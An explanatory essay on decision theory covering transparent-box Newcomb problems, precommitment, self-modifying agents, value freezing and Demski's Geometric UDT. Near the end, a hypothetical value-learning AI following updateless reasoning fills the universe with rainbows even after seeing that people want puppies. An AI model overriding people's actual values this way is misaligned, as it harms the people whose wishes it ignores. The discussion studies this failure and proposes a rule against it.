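| Simulations that reproduce F exactly | A polynomial that can be written with only non-negative coefficients | Best policies are ratifiable |
| Simulations that come ever closer to F | Continuous | Some ratifiable policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies |
| Simulations that match F only near the agent's own policy | Differentiable, roughly meaning smooth | Best policies are ratifiable |
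| Generalised Generalised Thirding | Differentiable | Best policies are ratifiable |

The last method needs no simulations. The agent's credence that it is a particular part of the world increases with how strongly that part's behaviour responds to changes in the agent's policy, and with how often that part is expected to act. In all the methods except the approximate one, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any single act would raise its expected payoff under the prior.

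The transparent-box problem meets the conditions if the simulated copies randomise independently. If the player leaves a full box with probability *p* and an empty one with probability *r*, the probability that both simulated copies leave is *p* × *r*, a smooth function of *p* and *r*. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues extend their result to agents with several possible observations. They treat each observation separately and hold fixed what the agent would do after the others. "Always leave" and "always take" are therefore both ratifiable for a CDT agent that cares about the real player's payoff.

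Their result thus permits the best policy without requiring it, and a ratifiable policy can be very bad. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets her first choice. Their choices are correlated as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Since there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which has an expected payoff of about 2.19 and is ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, with an expected payoff of about 2.08. So is cooperating about 36% of the time, which has the lowest expected payoff of all her policies, about 1.68.

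The method can fail when F has sudden jumps. Nozick's rule against randomising produces such a jump, since even a tiny chance of taking the small box means that the big one is empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that some problems with jumps have a best policy that CDT can't ratify under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, regards its act as that copy's act, and gives no credence to being in situations that can't occur. The method also requires the linked parties to randomise independently each time they choose.

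These may also not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and infinitely many sets of weights would do so equally well. Someone like DiGiovanni, who finds it bizarre to adjust one's beliefs to suit a decision theory, will see this as working backwards from the answer. The approach does show that a causal theory can accept the updateless plan, but it gives no independent reason to think the agent is inside the forecast. The standard for a good policy is also evidential. If the forecast came from the player's genes, a CDT agent planning at any time after birth would choose to take both boxes.

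### A simulation that might be of someone else

The post *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case where simulation reasoning and the best policy lead to different acts. A predictor draws a program at random from a huge set and runs it to decide whether to put $1,000,000 in the big box. The player is also a program from this set. Before choosing, the player learns whether the predictor drew the player's program. The program in the trial run receives the message that the two programs are the same.

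A program that receives this message seems to have good reason to leave the small box. It is almost certainly in the predictor's trial run, where leaving the small box puts a million dollars in somebody's box. But a programmer who wants the player to make as much money as possible should write a program that always takes both boxes, because the choice of program doesn't affect which program the predictor draws.

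A commenter simplified the case to two programs that differ only in what they do when they receive the message. One leaves the small box and the other takes it. The predictor is equally likely to draw either.

| Player's program | Predictor draws the leaving program | Predictor draws the taking program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

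The taking program earns $500 more on average. The player's choice of program doesn't affect the million, which depends on the program the predictor happens to draw.

According to another reply, the disagreement comes from the choice of prior and from whom the program cares about. If the agent's prior is that the predictor always draws the player's own program, leaving is best. If the draw is random, a program that cares equally about every player should still leave, because in the trial run it can give another player a million dollars, but a program that cares only about its own winnings should take. In the transparent-box problem, the predictor always simulates the player it is about to pay, so the player's choice of policy also determines what the simulations do.

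### Selfish and altruistic copies in Armstrong's theory

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* tries to avoid the disputed probabilities. It uses only the probabilities that an outside observer would assign to each world, the agent's values, and the links between its decisions and those of other agents. Copies may assume that they will all make the same choice if that assumption comes true whenever they all make it. Each copy then picks the option with the best expected result under that assumption. Armstrong regards the theory as a version of UDT for problems about self-location.

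He applies it to a Beauty who can buy a coupon every time she wakes. The coupon costs £*x* and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A Beauty who cares about the total winnings of all her awakenings counts one loss of *x* after heads and two gains of 1 − *x* after tails:

0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

She buys at any price below £2/3, as expected of a thirder. If she cares about average winnings per awakening, she counts the gain after tails only once and buys below £1/2, like a halfer. The two Beauties agree about the coin and the number of awakenings, and differ only in how they combine the copies' winnings.

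The selfish case is harder because "selfish" can mean two things when identical copies exist. In Armstrong's variant, the experimenters create either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White after heads, with equal chances for each, and both after tails. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty and is indifferent to a world in which Snow White exists instead. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White after tails, but after heads she cares about whichever of them exists, since that person is mentally identical to her. The physically selfish Beauty pays up to £2/3 and the psychologically selfish one up to £1/2.

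In the three-copy case, neither kind of selfishness gives the empty-box copy a reason to leave the small box. The real player who would get the $10,000 is physically someone else and, after seeing a full box, is no longer mentally identical to the copy. Armstrong's principle that an agent can commit itself to a later choice doesn't bind the copy either, because it excludes later copies with different preferences. Altruistic copies still want the same outcome and can follow the plan.

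Wei Dai objected to how an earlier version of the theory treated selfishness. In that version, a selfish agent acted like someone who cares about the average payoff of all the people it might be. Dai imagines 100 people and a fair coin. Experimenters tell 99 of them how the coin landed and tell the remaining person the opposite. You hear "heads" and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The natural answer is to pay anything up to $0.99. But the earlier version averages over everyone who heard "heads", since you might be any of them. If the ticket costs *x* dollars, these people gain an average of 1 − *x* dollars when the coin landed heads, and the one person who heard "heads" loses *x* dollars when it landed tails. Because heads and tails are weighted equally, you should pay no more than $0.50 under this rule.

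The rule doesn't account for your being far more likely to hear "heads" if it was true. Dai added that an agent following the rule would change its betting odds only when evidence ruled out being in some world altogether. In an infinite universe, where every observation happens somewhere, the agent would never learn from evidence. Armstrong first replied that averaging over all 100 people gives $0.99, but Dai pointed out that the rule averaged only over the people one might be. Armstrong then granted that the calculation would have to include how likely one was to hear "heads" in each world.

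Armstrong's later distinction between two kinds of selfishness addresses part of the objection. A physically selfish person cares about one particular body, which had a 99% chance of hearing "heads" if the coin landed heads and a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the limit is $0.99. A psychologically selfish person who cares about whoever has heard "heads" still has a limit of $0.50. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their own definition of it will have a motive to do so.

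## Preventing the split in advance

The earlier self can foresee that its later selves will depart from the plan. Until it looks in the box, it can try to stop them by committing itself to leave the small box behind, by refusing to look, or by changing what it will care about afterwards. Which of these it has reason to do depends on its decision theory and on whether the predictor has already made its prediction.

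### Three moments for committing

A player can commit itself in advance to leaving the small box. For example, it could give a friend $1,001, to be returned only if it leaves the small box. If the other box is empty, taking the $1,000 would then leave the player $1 down overall. If the other box is full, the player would end up with $9,999 by taking the $1,000 and $10,000 by leaving it. Both later selves would therefore leave the small box, even under CDT or EDT, and the player would get its deposit back. In Schwarz's terms, the deposit makes "always leave" implementable.

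The post *Pre-commitment* states that the predictor must be able to detect a commitment and the player must follow through on it. A firm decision would be enough if it met both conditions, so only players who would otherwise change their minds need a deposit.

A CDT player wants to make the deposit only if it can affect the forecast. Before the forecast, making the deposit causes the predictor to expect "always leave". With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this raises the player's expected payoff from $1,100 to $9,900, so the deposit is worth up to $8,800. After the forecast, the deposit can't change what is in the box and would only stop the player from taking the $1,000, so the player would refuse it even if it were free. A player who had made the deposit earlier would now pay up to $1,000 to get out of it, so the deposit has to be irreversible.

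Under EDT, the player wants the deposit both before and after the forecast. A deposit made after the forecast doesn't put money in the box, but it is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box. Once the player has looked in the box, the player takes the $1,000.

| Theory | Before the prediction | After the prediction, before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Commits, if this can affect the prediction | Doesn't commit | Takes, unless already committed |
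| EDT | Commits | Commits, or avoids looking | Takes, unless already committed |
| UDT | Needs no commitment | Needs no commitment | Leaves |

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor that makes its forecast before the player is born. A CDT player can then never commit in time, while an EDT player can still commit at any point before it sees the boxes. But EDT also needs a time when the player doesn't know what the boxes contain. In a footnote, Meacham imagines an agent whose first beliefs already include the contents, and under EDT this agent takes both boxes even if it can commit. A UDT agent would do the same if its prior ruled out a full box under every policy.

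One objection from economics is that UDT already assumes commitment by treating the player as a program that the player can't alter, so it only seems to need none. A defender can reply that some agents really are programs. Someone designing such an agent has to choose a program that will leave the small box behind without a separate commitment device for each new problem.

### Paying not to look

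Suppose an EDT player has no way to commit but can keep its eyes shut. It then faces Newcomb's original problem with a smaller prize, and leaves the small box. With a predictor that is right with probability *q*, its expected payoffs are:

- Eyes shut: 10,000*q*, or $9,900 at *q* = 0.99
- Eyes open: 1,000*q* + 11,000(1 − *q*), or $1,100 at *q* = 0.99

The difference is 20,000*q* − 11,000, so at *q* = 0.99 the player would pay up to $8,800 to stay ignorant. The price falls to zero at *q* = 0.55, the accuracy at which "always leave" stops being the best policy.

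These figures assume the predictor foresees that the player will shut its eyes and forecasts what it will do without looking. Under the original rule, the forecast depends only on what the player would do after looking, and an EDT player who looked would take. A predictor that stuck to this rule would usually leave the box empty even if the player never looked. Shutting its eyes and leaving would then be worth only $100 on average, while taking would still be worth $1,100, so the player would have no reason to pay. If the player assigns probability *s* to the forecast allowing for its shut eyes, leaving with its eyes shut is worth 9,900*s* + 100(1 − *s*) dollars, which is more than $1,100 if *s* is above about 10%.

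A CDT player wouldn't pay anything to avoid looking, because it takes the $1,000 with its eyes shut as well.

Free information normally can't make a decision worse on average, because the agent can ignore it, but the EDT player can't ignore what it sees here. It prefers to leave the small box while it doesn't know whether the other box is full, yet it knows in advance that it would take the small box whether it saw the other box full or empty.

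In *Can you control the past*, Joe Carlsmith gives an ordinary case in which avoiding news does not change the odds. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that their candidate lost yesterday's election should still think so if they refuse to read the newspaper. But for the EDT player, shutting its eyes and leaving the small box raises the probability of a full box from 1% to 99%, because the predictor responded to what the player would do. A causal decision theorist would object that the box was already full or empty when the player paid, so the $8,800 bought nothing. The EDT player can reply that players who pay usually find $10,000, while players who look usually find an empty box.

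Meacham discusses a betting case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which EDT also does better without information. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Someone who bets on the Yankees every time can expect to gain $7. But before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the player will win or lose it. After hearing that the bet will win, an EDT player prefers the Red Sox because they pay $2 instead of $1. After hearing that it will lose, the player still prefers the Red Sox because the loss is $1 instead of $2. An EDT player therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7.

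An EDT player that could commit itself before the announcements would bet on the Yankees throughout. It would also pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear them. A CDT player doesn't need to commit or pay. It learns nothing from the announcements about how its bet would affect its winnings, so it keeps betting on the Yankees.

Carlsmith doubts that the EDT player's reasoning would ever settle on a bet. If the player hears that it will lose and is about to bet on the Red Sox, it can infer that the Yankees will win. It should then bet on the Yankees, but that bet would win, which contradicts the announcement. The transparent-box problem doesn't have this difficulty, because the player can already see what is in the boxes.

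### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Economists studied this kind of conflict before Newcomb's problem appeared in print. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) deals with people whose preferences between earlier and later rewards shift as time passes. A person who foresees the shift can precommit, making sure today that tomorrow's self will do what is best by today's preferences. If that is impossible, they can rule out every plan they would later abandon and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called consistent planning.

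Later economists called planners who don't foresee their change of mind *naive* and those who do *sophisticated*. Shefrin (2025), in a survey of such models, counts two kinds of behaviour as dynamically inconsistent: repeatedly putting off a task, and planning which risks to accept but then changing the plan as events unfold. The transparent-box problem is of the second kind. Seeing what is in the box causes the change of mind, so shutting one's eyes can help. Christiano points out that this wouldn't help the creature whose goals change at midnight, because the passage of time is enough to change them.

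A *resolute* planner carries out its plan because it adopted that plan, even if another act would look better when judged afresh. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier are the best-known defenders of resolute choice.

Suppose each of the three kinds of planner can pay $1 to make a binding commitment before looking. All three otherwise follow EDT, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

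| Planner | What it expects of its later selves | Pays the $1 fee? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | They will leave | No | $1,100 |
| Sophisticated | They will take unless committed | Yes | $9,899 |
| Resolute | They will leave | No | $9,900 |

The naive and resolute planners have the same plan and the same expectations. They differ only in that the resolute planner is right about what it will do. If the sophisticated planner had to look and couldn't commit beforehand, it could expect to carry out only the plan "always take", and it would do no better than the naive planner.

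Sophisticated planners treat their later choices as facts to plan around. In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz writes that the most popular view in dynamic decision theory is that agents should treat their future selves as they would treat someone else, and he agrees.

It is still odd for an earlier self to restrict the choices of a later self that knows everything it knows and more, since people ordinarily want the better-informed person to decide. If the two selves have the same values and care only about the real world, the wish to overrule the later self needs some other explanation. Christiano's explanation is that the later self's values have changed. The earlier self then has an ordinary reason not to trust the later one to act for it, just as a person might not let a better-informed rival make decisions for them.

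### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Some philosophers conclude that agents who break their plans lack the ability to bind themselves, and that their decision theory is not at fault. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued for this in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10. Each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts them all. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself in advance to a finite number of pieces, she could have most of the apple and stay in Eden.

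Meacham points out that "binding" can mean either having an extra option, like the deposit, that leads straight to the outcome of a plan, or having the willpower to carry a plan through. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent who always acts on CDT or EDT, because an agent who carried out a plan that the theory forbids would no longer be acting on the theory. Arntzenius and his colleagues must therefore mean the extra option.

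He then rejects their defence. A problem with an extra option is a different problem, so showing that EDT does well there doesn't excuse how badly it does in the original. The defence would work if every theory led to disaster without binding, since no theory could then do better. Meacham shows that some theories avoid it by constructing one, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. For each strategy *S*, which specifies an act for every decision the agent might face, the agent calculates

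CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w*, given *S*) × iu(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*

where ic stands for the agent's initial beliefs and iu for its initial utilities. It then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. In effect, it acts as it would have bound itself to act at the beginning, whether or not it had the chance. This is also how the theory differs from McClennen's and Gauthier's proposals: on Meacham's reading, they require the agent to have actually made a plan or commitment earlier, while a cohesive agent need not have thought about the problem before.

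Cohesive decision theory is very similar to UDT and gives what the agent has learned the same limited role. Its causal and evidential versions differ in how the agent calculates the probability of a world given a strategy. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent's first beliefs, only the evidential version leaves the small box. Meacham also has to decide which beliefs count as initial. He thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever the agent happened to believe first, and finds it more attractive to use the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence.

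Schwarz is more sympathetic to the defence. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he calls it uncontroversial that someone who knows about the game before the forecast should commit to leaving the small box if they can. He is inclined to accept that an ideally rational agent must be able to make such a commitment. But in his view, a player who commits turns their later self into an automaton that makes no decision. A rational agent might therefore leave the small box, although it couldn't rationally decide to leave it.

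### Committing before knowing the game

Most players would not know about the game before the predictor made its forecast. They could still commit to leaving the small box in any Newcomb problem they meet, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has recommended. The argument is that this disposition pays well in Newcomb problems and makes no difference elsewhere.

Schwarz argues that a commitment to taking one box in Newcomb's problem can make a difference elsewhere. In a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon works out what the player would do in the original problem and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the player would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so players committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those committed to taking both get $1,001,000.

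With flawless predictors, committing to one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. A player who commits therefore gains on average only if they are at least slightly more likely to face the original problem than Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think that they are, and he doesn't accept that his demon is less fair than Newcomb's.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and that trustworthy people benefit from this, while few people reward untrustworthiness. Schwarz answered that people in everyday life also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so they may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy. That weakens the comparison with Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't show that people are as likely to meet a demon that punishes a cooperative disposition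 as someone who rewards it. Newcomb's Revenge is less of a worry for a player who commits to a policy only for games it has already heard of, because the player knows which predictor it faces.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can commit itself for many problems at once. A CDT agent has a reason to do this, because future predictors will respond to the new procedure. But it judges each possible procedure by the effects of switching to it, and these effects don't include forecasts that predictors have already made.

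Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on 1 March and will later play two transparent-box games. In one, the predictor examines it on 2 March. In the other, the predictor examined it on 28 February and is good enough to have foreseen the rewrite. The agent compares its options as follows:

- For the forecast of 2 March, a program that always leaves causes the predictor to expect this, so it is worth $9,900 against $1,100 for one that always takes.
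- For the forecast of 28 February, no program can change what is in the box, so a program that takes is worth $1,000 more than one that leaves, whatever the box holds.

The agent therefore writes a program that leaves the small box in the game with the later forecast and takes it in the other. This program is called *Son-of-CDT*. A commenter on Carlsmith's post explains that it still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite, even if the predictor could foresee the result of the rewrite. The commenter concludes that a CDT agent cannot fully repair itself. The program's choice probably depends on whether the rewrite affects the forecast, not on the date of the forecast alone. If a predictor made its forecast in April from a scan taken in February, the new program would still take the small box.

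An EDT agent's rewrite leaves fewer gaps, because it covers forecasts made before the rewrite, though not observations made before it. If the agent hasn't yet looked in the box, writing a program that always leaves the small box is good evidence that the predictor foresaw this, so the new program also leaves it in the game with the February forecast. But if the agent has already seen an empty box, it gains nothing by writing a program that leaves the small box in that game. An agent that follows UDT has no reason to rewrite itself in either case.

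An EDT agent would want to replace EDT, which may seem to count against the theory. Meacham considers it a point in a theory's favour if it recommends itself, and notes that EDT does not when both boxes are transparent. However, he makes an exception for agents who expect their values to change. If someone values everyone's happiness now but expects to value only money later, EDT will recommend becoming an agent that goes on promoting happiness. This shows only that the person dislikes their future goals, not that anything is wrong with EDT.

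Meacham assumes that the player's values stay the same in the transparent-box problem, so he doesn't apply the exception there. On Christiano's account, opening the box changes what the player cares about, so the exception applies. This fits Christiano's conclusion that reflective stability is a weak argument for leaving the small box.

### A compromise among later copies

If the problem is that the player's values change, the player could also rewrite those values. Christiano suggests that an agent able to modify itself at some time T would benefit from adopting an efficient compromise among all the copies that branch off after T. He uses "copies" to mean both duplicates in the same world and the different selves that an agent could become.

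In the two-city case, each copy can give up $1 so that the other gets $2. Before the bell, the man could arrange for each copy to keep valuing the other's money as much as its own. Each copy would then end up with $2 instead of $1.

Wei Dai asked Christiano how this compromise differs from freezing one's preferences. If the agent stops its preferences from changing, all the later copies want the same thing and have nothing to compromise about. Christiano might instead mean a compromise among the preferences the copies would have had if the agent hadn't frozen them. In that case, Dai asked what would justify choosing the compromise over freezing.

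Christiano answered that the two are equivalent here. If an agent's preferences will turn into either A or B at random, he thinks it is worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of A and B instead. The player before the boxes already cares about both later selves in proportion to their probability, so a mixture with those weights matches its current preferences. This is not true of every agent. If the midnight creature will want either joy or justice on Tuesday, a compromise between them would include no art, which is all it would pursue if its Monday values were frozen.

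He was more doubtful about freezing one's preferences in general. He thinks an agent's complicated relationships with its past and future copies make it unclear whether it should do so, unless it gives up very little by doing so. His proposal leaves open the bargaining problem of how the copies should weigh their interests.

### Freezing or rewinding

An agent that has already looked faces another choice. Dai's question concerns selfish agents whose concern narrows as they observe more. Such an agent could freeze its values as they are now, or it could rewind them to an earlier state. For an empty-box self that will play again and will follow UDT after any change, the options work out as follows:

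| What the empty-box self does | With the empty box in front of it | In a later game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps changing as before | Takes | Takes |
| Freezes its present values | Takes | Leaves |
| Rewinds to before it looked | Leaves | Leaves |

Dai expects an artificial agent of this kind to freeze its values, because it judges the options by what it wants now. Rewinding costs the empty-box self $1,000 and helps only the full-box self, which it no longer cares about. Dai suggests that people might judge differently because they don't evaluate themselves only by their current goals. Someone might decide that it was a mistake to let an observation change their values and want to undo the change.

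It is hard to say how far back such a person should rewind. Rewinding to just before the bell would make the bell copy care about the other copy again. Rewinding to before the first observation would make the person care about everyone equally, so they would no longer be selfish at all. Dai also mentions a third option: keeping an "irrational" decision procedure because one values having one that isn't too alien. He doesn't choose among the three.

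Christiano would want to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he is, but he doesn't particularly want to rewind changes that have already happened. He thinks arguments from morality and decision theory can still lead people to care a good deal about their copies. If those arguments succeed, the empty-box self might act much as it would after rewinding, without restoring its old values.

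### Whether locking in values wrongs later selves

A commenter on Christiano's post objected to locking in one's values. If the earlier and later selves are one agent, it can keep its goals without doing anything wrong. But if they are distinct agents, as Christiano's account suggests, the earlier self is doing something like brainwashing another person into agreeing with it. The commenter compared this to keeping people from birth control against their wishes to save them from sin. Respecting other agents' preferences also makes it easier to cooperate with them, and an agent that overrides its successors loses some of that benefit.

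Christiano largely agreed. He thinks a creature with changing goals should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects those of other agents, and that the case for this is somewhat stronger because they are similar to it. He is inclined to be generous about how human values have changed over past millennia, because we could have been in those people's place, but he is more cautious about very new kinds of change.

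He makes an exception for the transparent-box problem, where he finds it unusually clear that the player should keep its values from changing. The player's present values are already a reasonable compromise among its possible later selves, and keeping them lets those selves make trades that benefit them all.

This answer works well in the two-city case, where both copies end up with an extra dollar. It also explains why the midnight creature is different, since freezing its Monday values would give Tuesday's goals no weight. It is less convincing for the transparent boxes, where the empty-box self gets nothing instead of $1,000 and the full-box self gets no more money than before. An empty-box self with locked-in values wouldn't complain, but the commenter worries that this is because the earlier self removed the values that would have made it complain. Christiano can reply that the earlier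 self gave the empty-box self's interests their due weight, although with an accurate predictor that weight is only 1%.

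## Cooperation among selves after the split

Christiano asks what the creature whose goals change at midnight could still do for its other selves if they arranged nothing before their goals diverged. Ordinary coordination is impossible because Monday's creature can affect Tuesday's but not the reverse. He sees two other ways to cooperate. The creature's choice may be correlated with the choices of its other selves, or an earlier self may have helped because it predicted repayment.

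### Correlation and predicted repayment

Suppose each day's creature can put one unit of effort into preparations that are worth three units to the next day's creature, whatever that creature's goals are. Tuesday's creature gets nothing from Wednesday's success. But if it reasons much as Monday's creature did, its decision to help is evidence that Monday's creature helped too. Let *d* be the amount by which its helping raises the probability that it received help. Under EDT, the expected value of helping is 3*d* − 1, so the creature should help if *d* is above one third. Christiano adds that this makes sense only if it is hard to stop the values from changing, since otherwise the creature would do better to preserve its own goals.

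Tuesday's creature can reward Monday's creature for preparing the ground by spending some of its effort on Monday's art. Monday's creature may have prepared the ground only because it predicted this. Christiano thinks that if Monday's creature was a good enough predictor, Tuesday's creature does best by at least making up for what Monday's creature gave up to do the preparation.

A commenter objected that both arguments depend on updateless reasoning. By Tuesday morning the creature can see whether the preparations are there. If they are, it has its three units and would lose one by helping or repaying anybody. If they aren't, helping won't produce them. The commenter thought the arguments could persuade only a creature that doesn't know whether it received help, or one that cares enough about worlds that seem not to be real, perhaps because it might be in a simulation. Christiano agreed.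 He said that readers without sympathy for UDT could skip the passage, which he had included to head off the complaint that it is unreasonable for the creature to work against itself.

The objection doesn't rule out every kind of repayment, however. Tuesday's creature has seen what Monday's did, but not what Wednesday's will do. If it spends a unit on art, this may be evidence that Wednesday's creature will spend a unit on joy. An EDT agent that updates on everything it sees can treat this evidence as a reason to spend the unit, unless it knows there will be no later self. A CDT agent can do so only if Wednesday's creature would see what Tuesday's did and follow its example.

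Copies that exist side by side are in a similar position. In the two-city case, each copy can give up $1 so that the other gets $2, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Under EDT, a copy that cares only about itself gives up the dollar if doing so raises the probability that the other does the same by more than 0.5. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies this reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, to civilisations too far apart to meet. He argues that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that some of them take ours into account.

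None of these reasons depends on the selves sharing a body. Christiano says this explicitly about the midnight creature, and DiGiovanni holds that even a person's decisions at different times are in principle no more unified than that. In economics, Jamison and Wegener's *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* proposes that people treat their future selves as separate persons, so that saving or dieting is a strategic interaction between several agents. It cites earlier neuroscientific studies in which similar brain systems were involved in imagining other minds and one's own future. That overlap is consistent with the proposal, but also with people vividly imagining a future self whom they regard as themselves.

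If the selves are separate parties, a debt to an earlier self needs some justification. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats cooperation with one's past self as a consideration in its own right. On that view, an agent's Tuesday self could repay its Monday self without expecting to gain anything. But evidential decision theory (EDT) offers no argument for this view to someone who doesn't already value such cooperation.

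### How much the selves can gain from each other

Christiano wants the player to keep its values stable, partly because it can then make trades that benefit all its later selves. A commenter replied that this adds little if the later selves follow EDT, because they are probably similar enough to achieve most of these trades through correlated choices. In the two-city case, each copy is a dollar better off if both give, whether they give because they still care about each other or because each sees its own choice as evidence of the other's.

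Stable values make a difference when only one copy can help the other. Suppose the bell copy can give up $1 to provide $2 to the silent copy, which can do nothing in return. A bell copy with its old values gives up the dollar, while one that cares only about itself keeps it. The commenter describes this as a one-way transfer from selves well placed to help to selves well placed to be helped, and some later selves will predictably lose by it.

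The other main benefit the commenter sees is changing which selves are likely to exist. In a footnote, the commenter wonders whether the transfers are also an example of this, since almost any change in what one does now gives one's later selves somewhat different memories. If so, it would be hard to say that a transfer made any particular later self worse off, because the self that would have kept the money never exists.

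The commenter still thinks stable values are good overall, but disagrees with Christiano about where the benefit comes from. Christiano partly concedes this when he says, elsewhere in the same discussion, that standard arguments from decision theory and morality are enough to make copies behave nearly efficiently towards each other. Much depends on the later selves' decision theory. Two copies that follow CDT and care only about themselves both keep their dollars, however alike they are, and stable values would provide the whole gain for them.

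Correlation also does not determine the terms of a trade, so the selves need a rule for dividing the gains. If one self can give a lot while losing little and the other can give only a little, "both give everything" may benefit only one of them.

### Updateless agents that don't learn

A proposal for such a rule came out of a different worry, that an agent following UDT may never learn. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who writes as SMK had suggested *open-minded updatelessness*, in which an agent revises its prior only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked or changes its mind about the principles for setting a prior. Ordinary observations don't lead it to revise its prior.

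The AI researcher Abram Demski defended a version of this idea in 2024. He imagined a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor comes back every week for another $100 and always refers to the same coin toss. For an agent that follows UDT, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so it keeps paying forever. Demski expected readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment for giving up so much for the sake of a world that never came about. Some said they would happily keep paying, and he conceded that the example works only on people who already share the intuition.

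He came to prefer another example. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards, who reward agents for choosing as an updating theory recommends. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent refuses to pay in a counterfactual mugging even when it sees that it is on Earth, because its policy still has to do well in the lizards' world. An agent needs a very broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and that prior gives some probability to many such rulers.

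One reader replied that ordinary agents have the same difficulty, since someone might avoid apples all their life in the hope that a god who never shows himself will reward them after death. The reader's remedy in both cases was a reasonable prior. Another pointed out that for every world that rewards an act there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger, but he doubted that all these influences would cancel out. The agent could avoid the problem by updating gradually, but it would lose some of UDT's gains. Another critic argued that no general method can identify in advance which updates are safe, because a predictor could penalise any of them.

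### Puppies and rainbows

The 2024 essay motivated the idea but didn't give a definite rule. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, November 2025) supplies one and introduces it with a problem about *value learning*, in which an AI has to find out what people value because they can't write it down. Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and a very powerful AI will find out which within seconds. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies 0. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90 and one full of rainbows 0.

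| The AI's policy | Expected value if people care only about their own world | Expected value if they care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what the evidence supports | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy by the prior is to make whatever people turn out to value, so an AI that follows UDT behaves as if it had updated. The last column describes what Demski calls *nosy neighbours*. People who value puppies want puppies even in the world where people value rainbows, and vice versa. The best policy by the prior is then "always make rainbows", because rainbows are worth slightly more, so the AI fills the universe with rainbows even when it can see that people want puppies.

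Something in the puppy world could depend on what happens in a rainbow world that doesn't exist, because someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of it. Demski also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple mathematical rules. Someone who cares about its patterns wherever they exist in mathematics, not only on a screen, has nosy values. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he doesn't want to rule the problem out by giving such values a probability of zero.

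### The rule of Geometric UDT

Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain and divides the gains by a rule that comes from the mathematician John Nash. The agent first splits its prior into hypotheses, H. It then needs a *fallback point*, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. For this he proposes the policy F that an updating agent would follow. Writing V(policy, H) for the expected utility of a policy if H is true, the agent chooses the policy with the highest product, over all hypotheses, of

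V(policy, H) − V(F, H)

Each factor is the gain over the fallback point. The choice has to exclude policies with a negative factor because, as a reader pointed out, the product of two losses is positive, so the formula alone could select a policy that is worse than the fallback point for everyone.

In the nosy version of the example, the fallback policy is to make puppies or rainbows, whichever the evidence suggests people value. This policy is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. "Always make rainbows" is worth 0 if they value puppies and 200 if they value rainbows. The rule excludes it because it does worse than the fallback by 90 on the first hypothesis, even though it does better by 100 on the second. No policy does better than the fallback on both hypotheses, because making more puppies means making fewer rainbows. All geometric UDT does here is protect people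 from having their actual values ignored.

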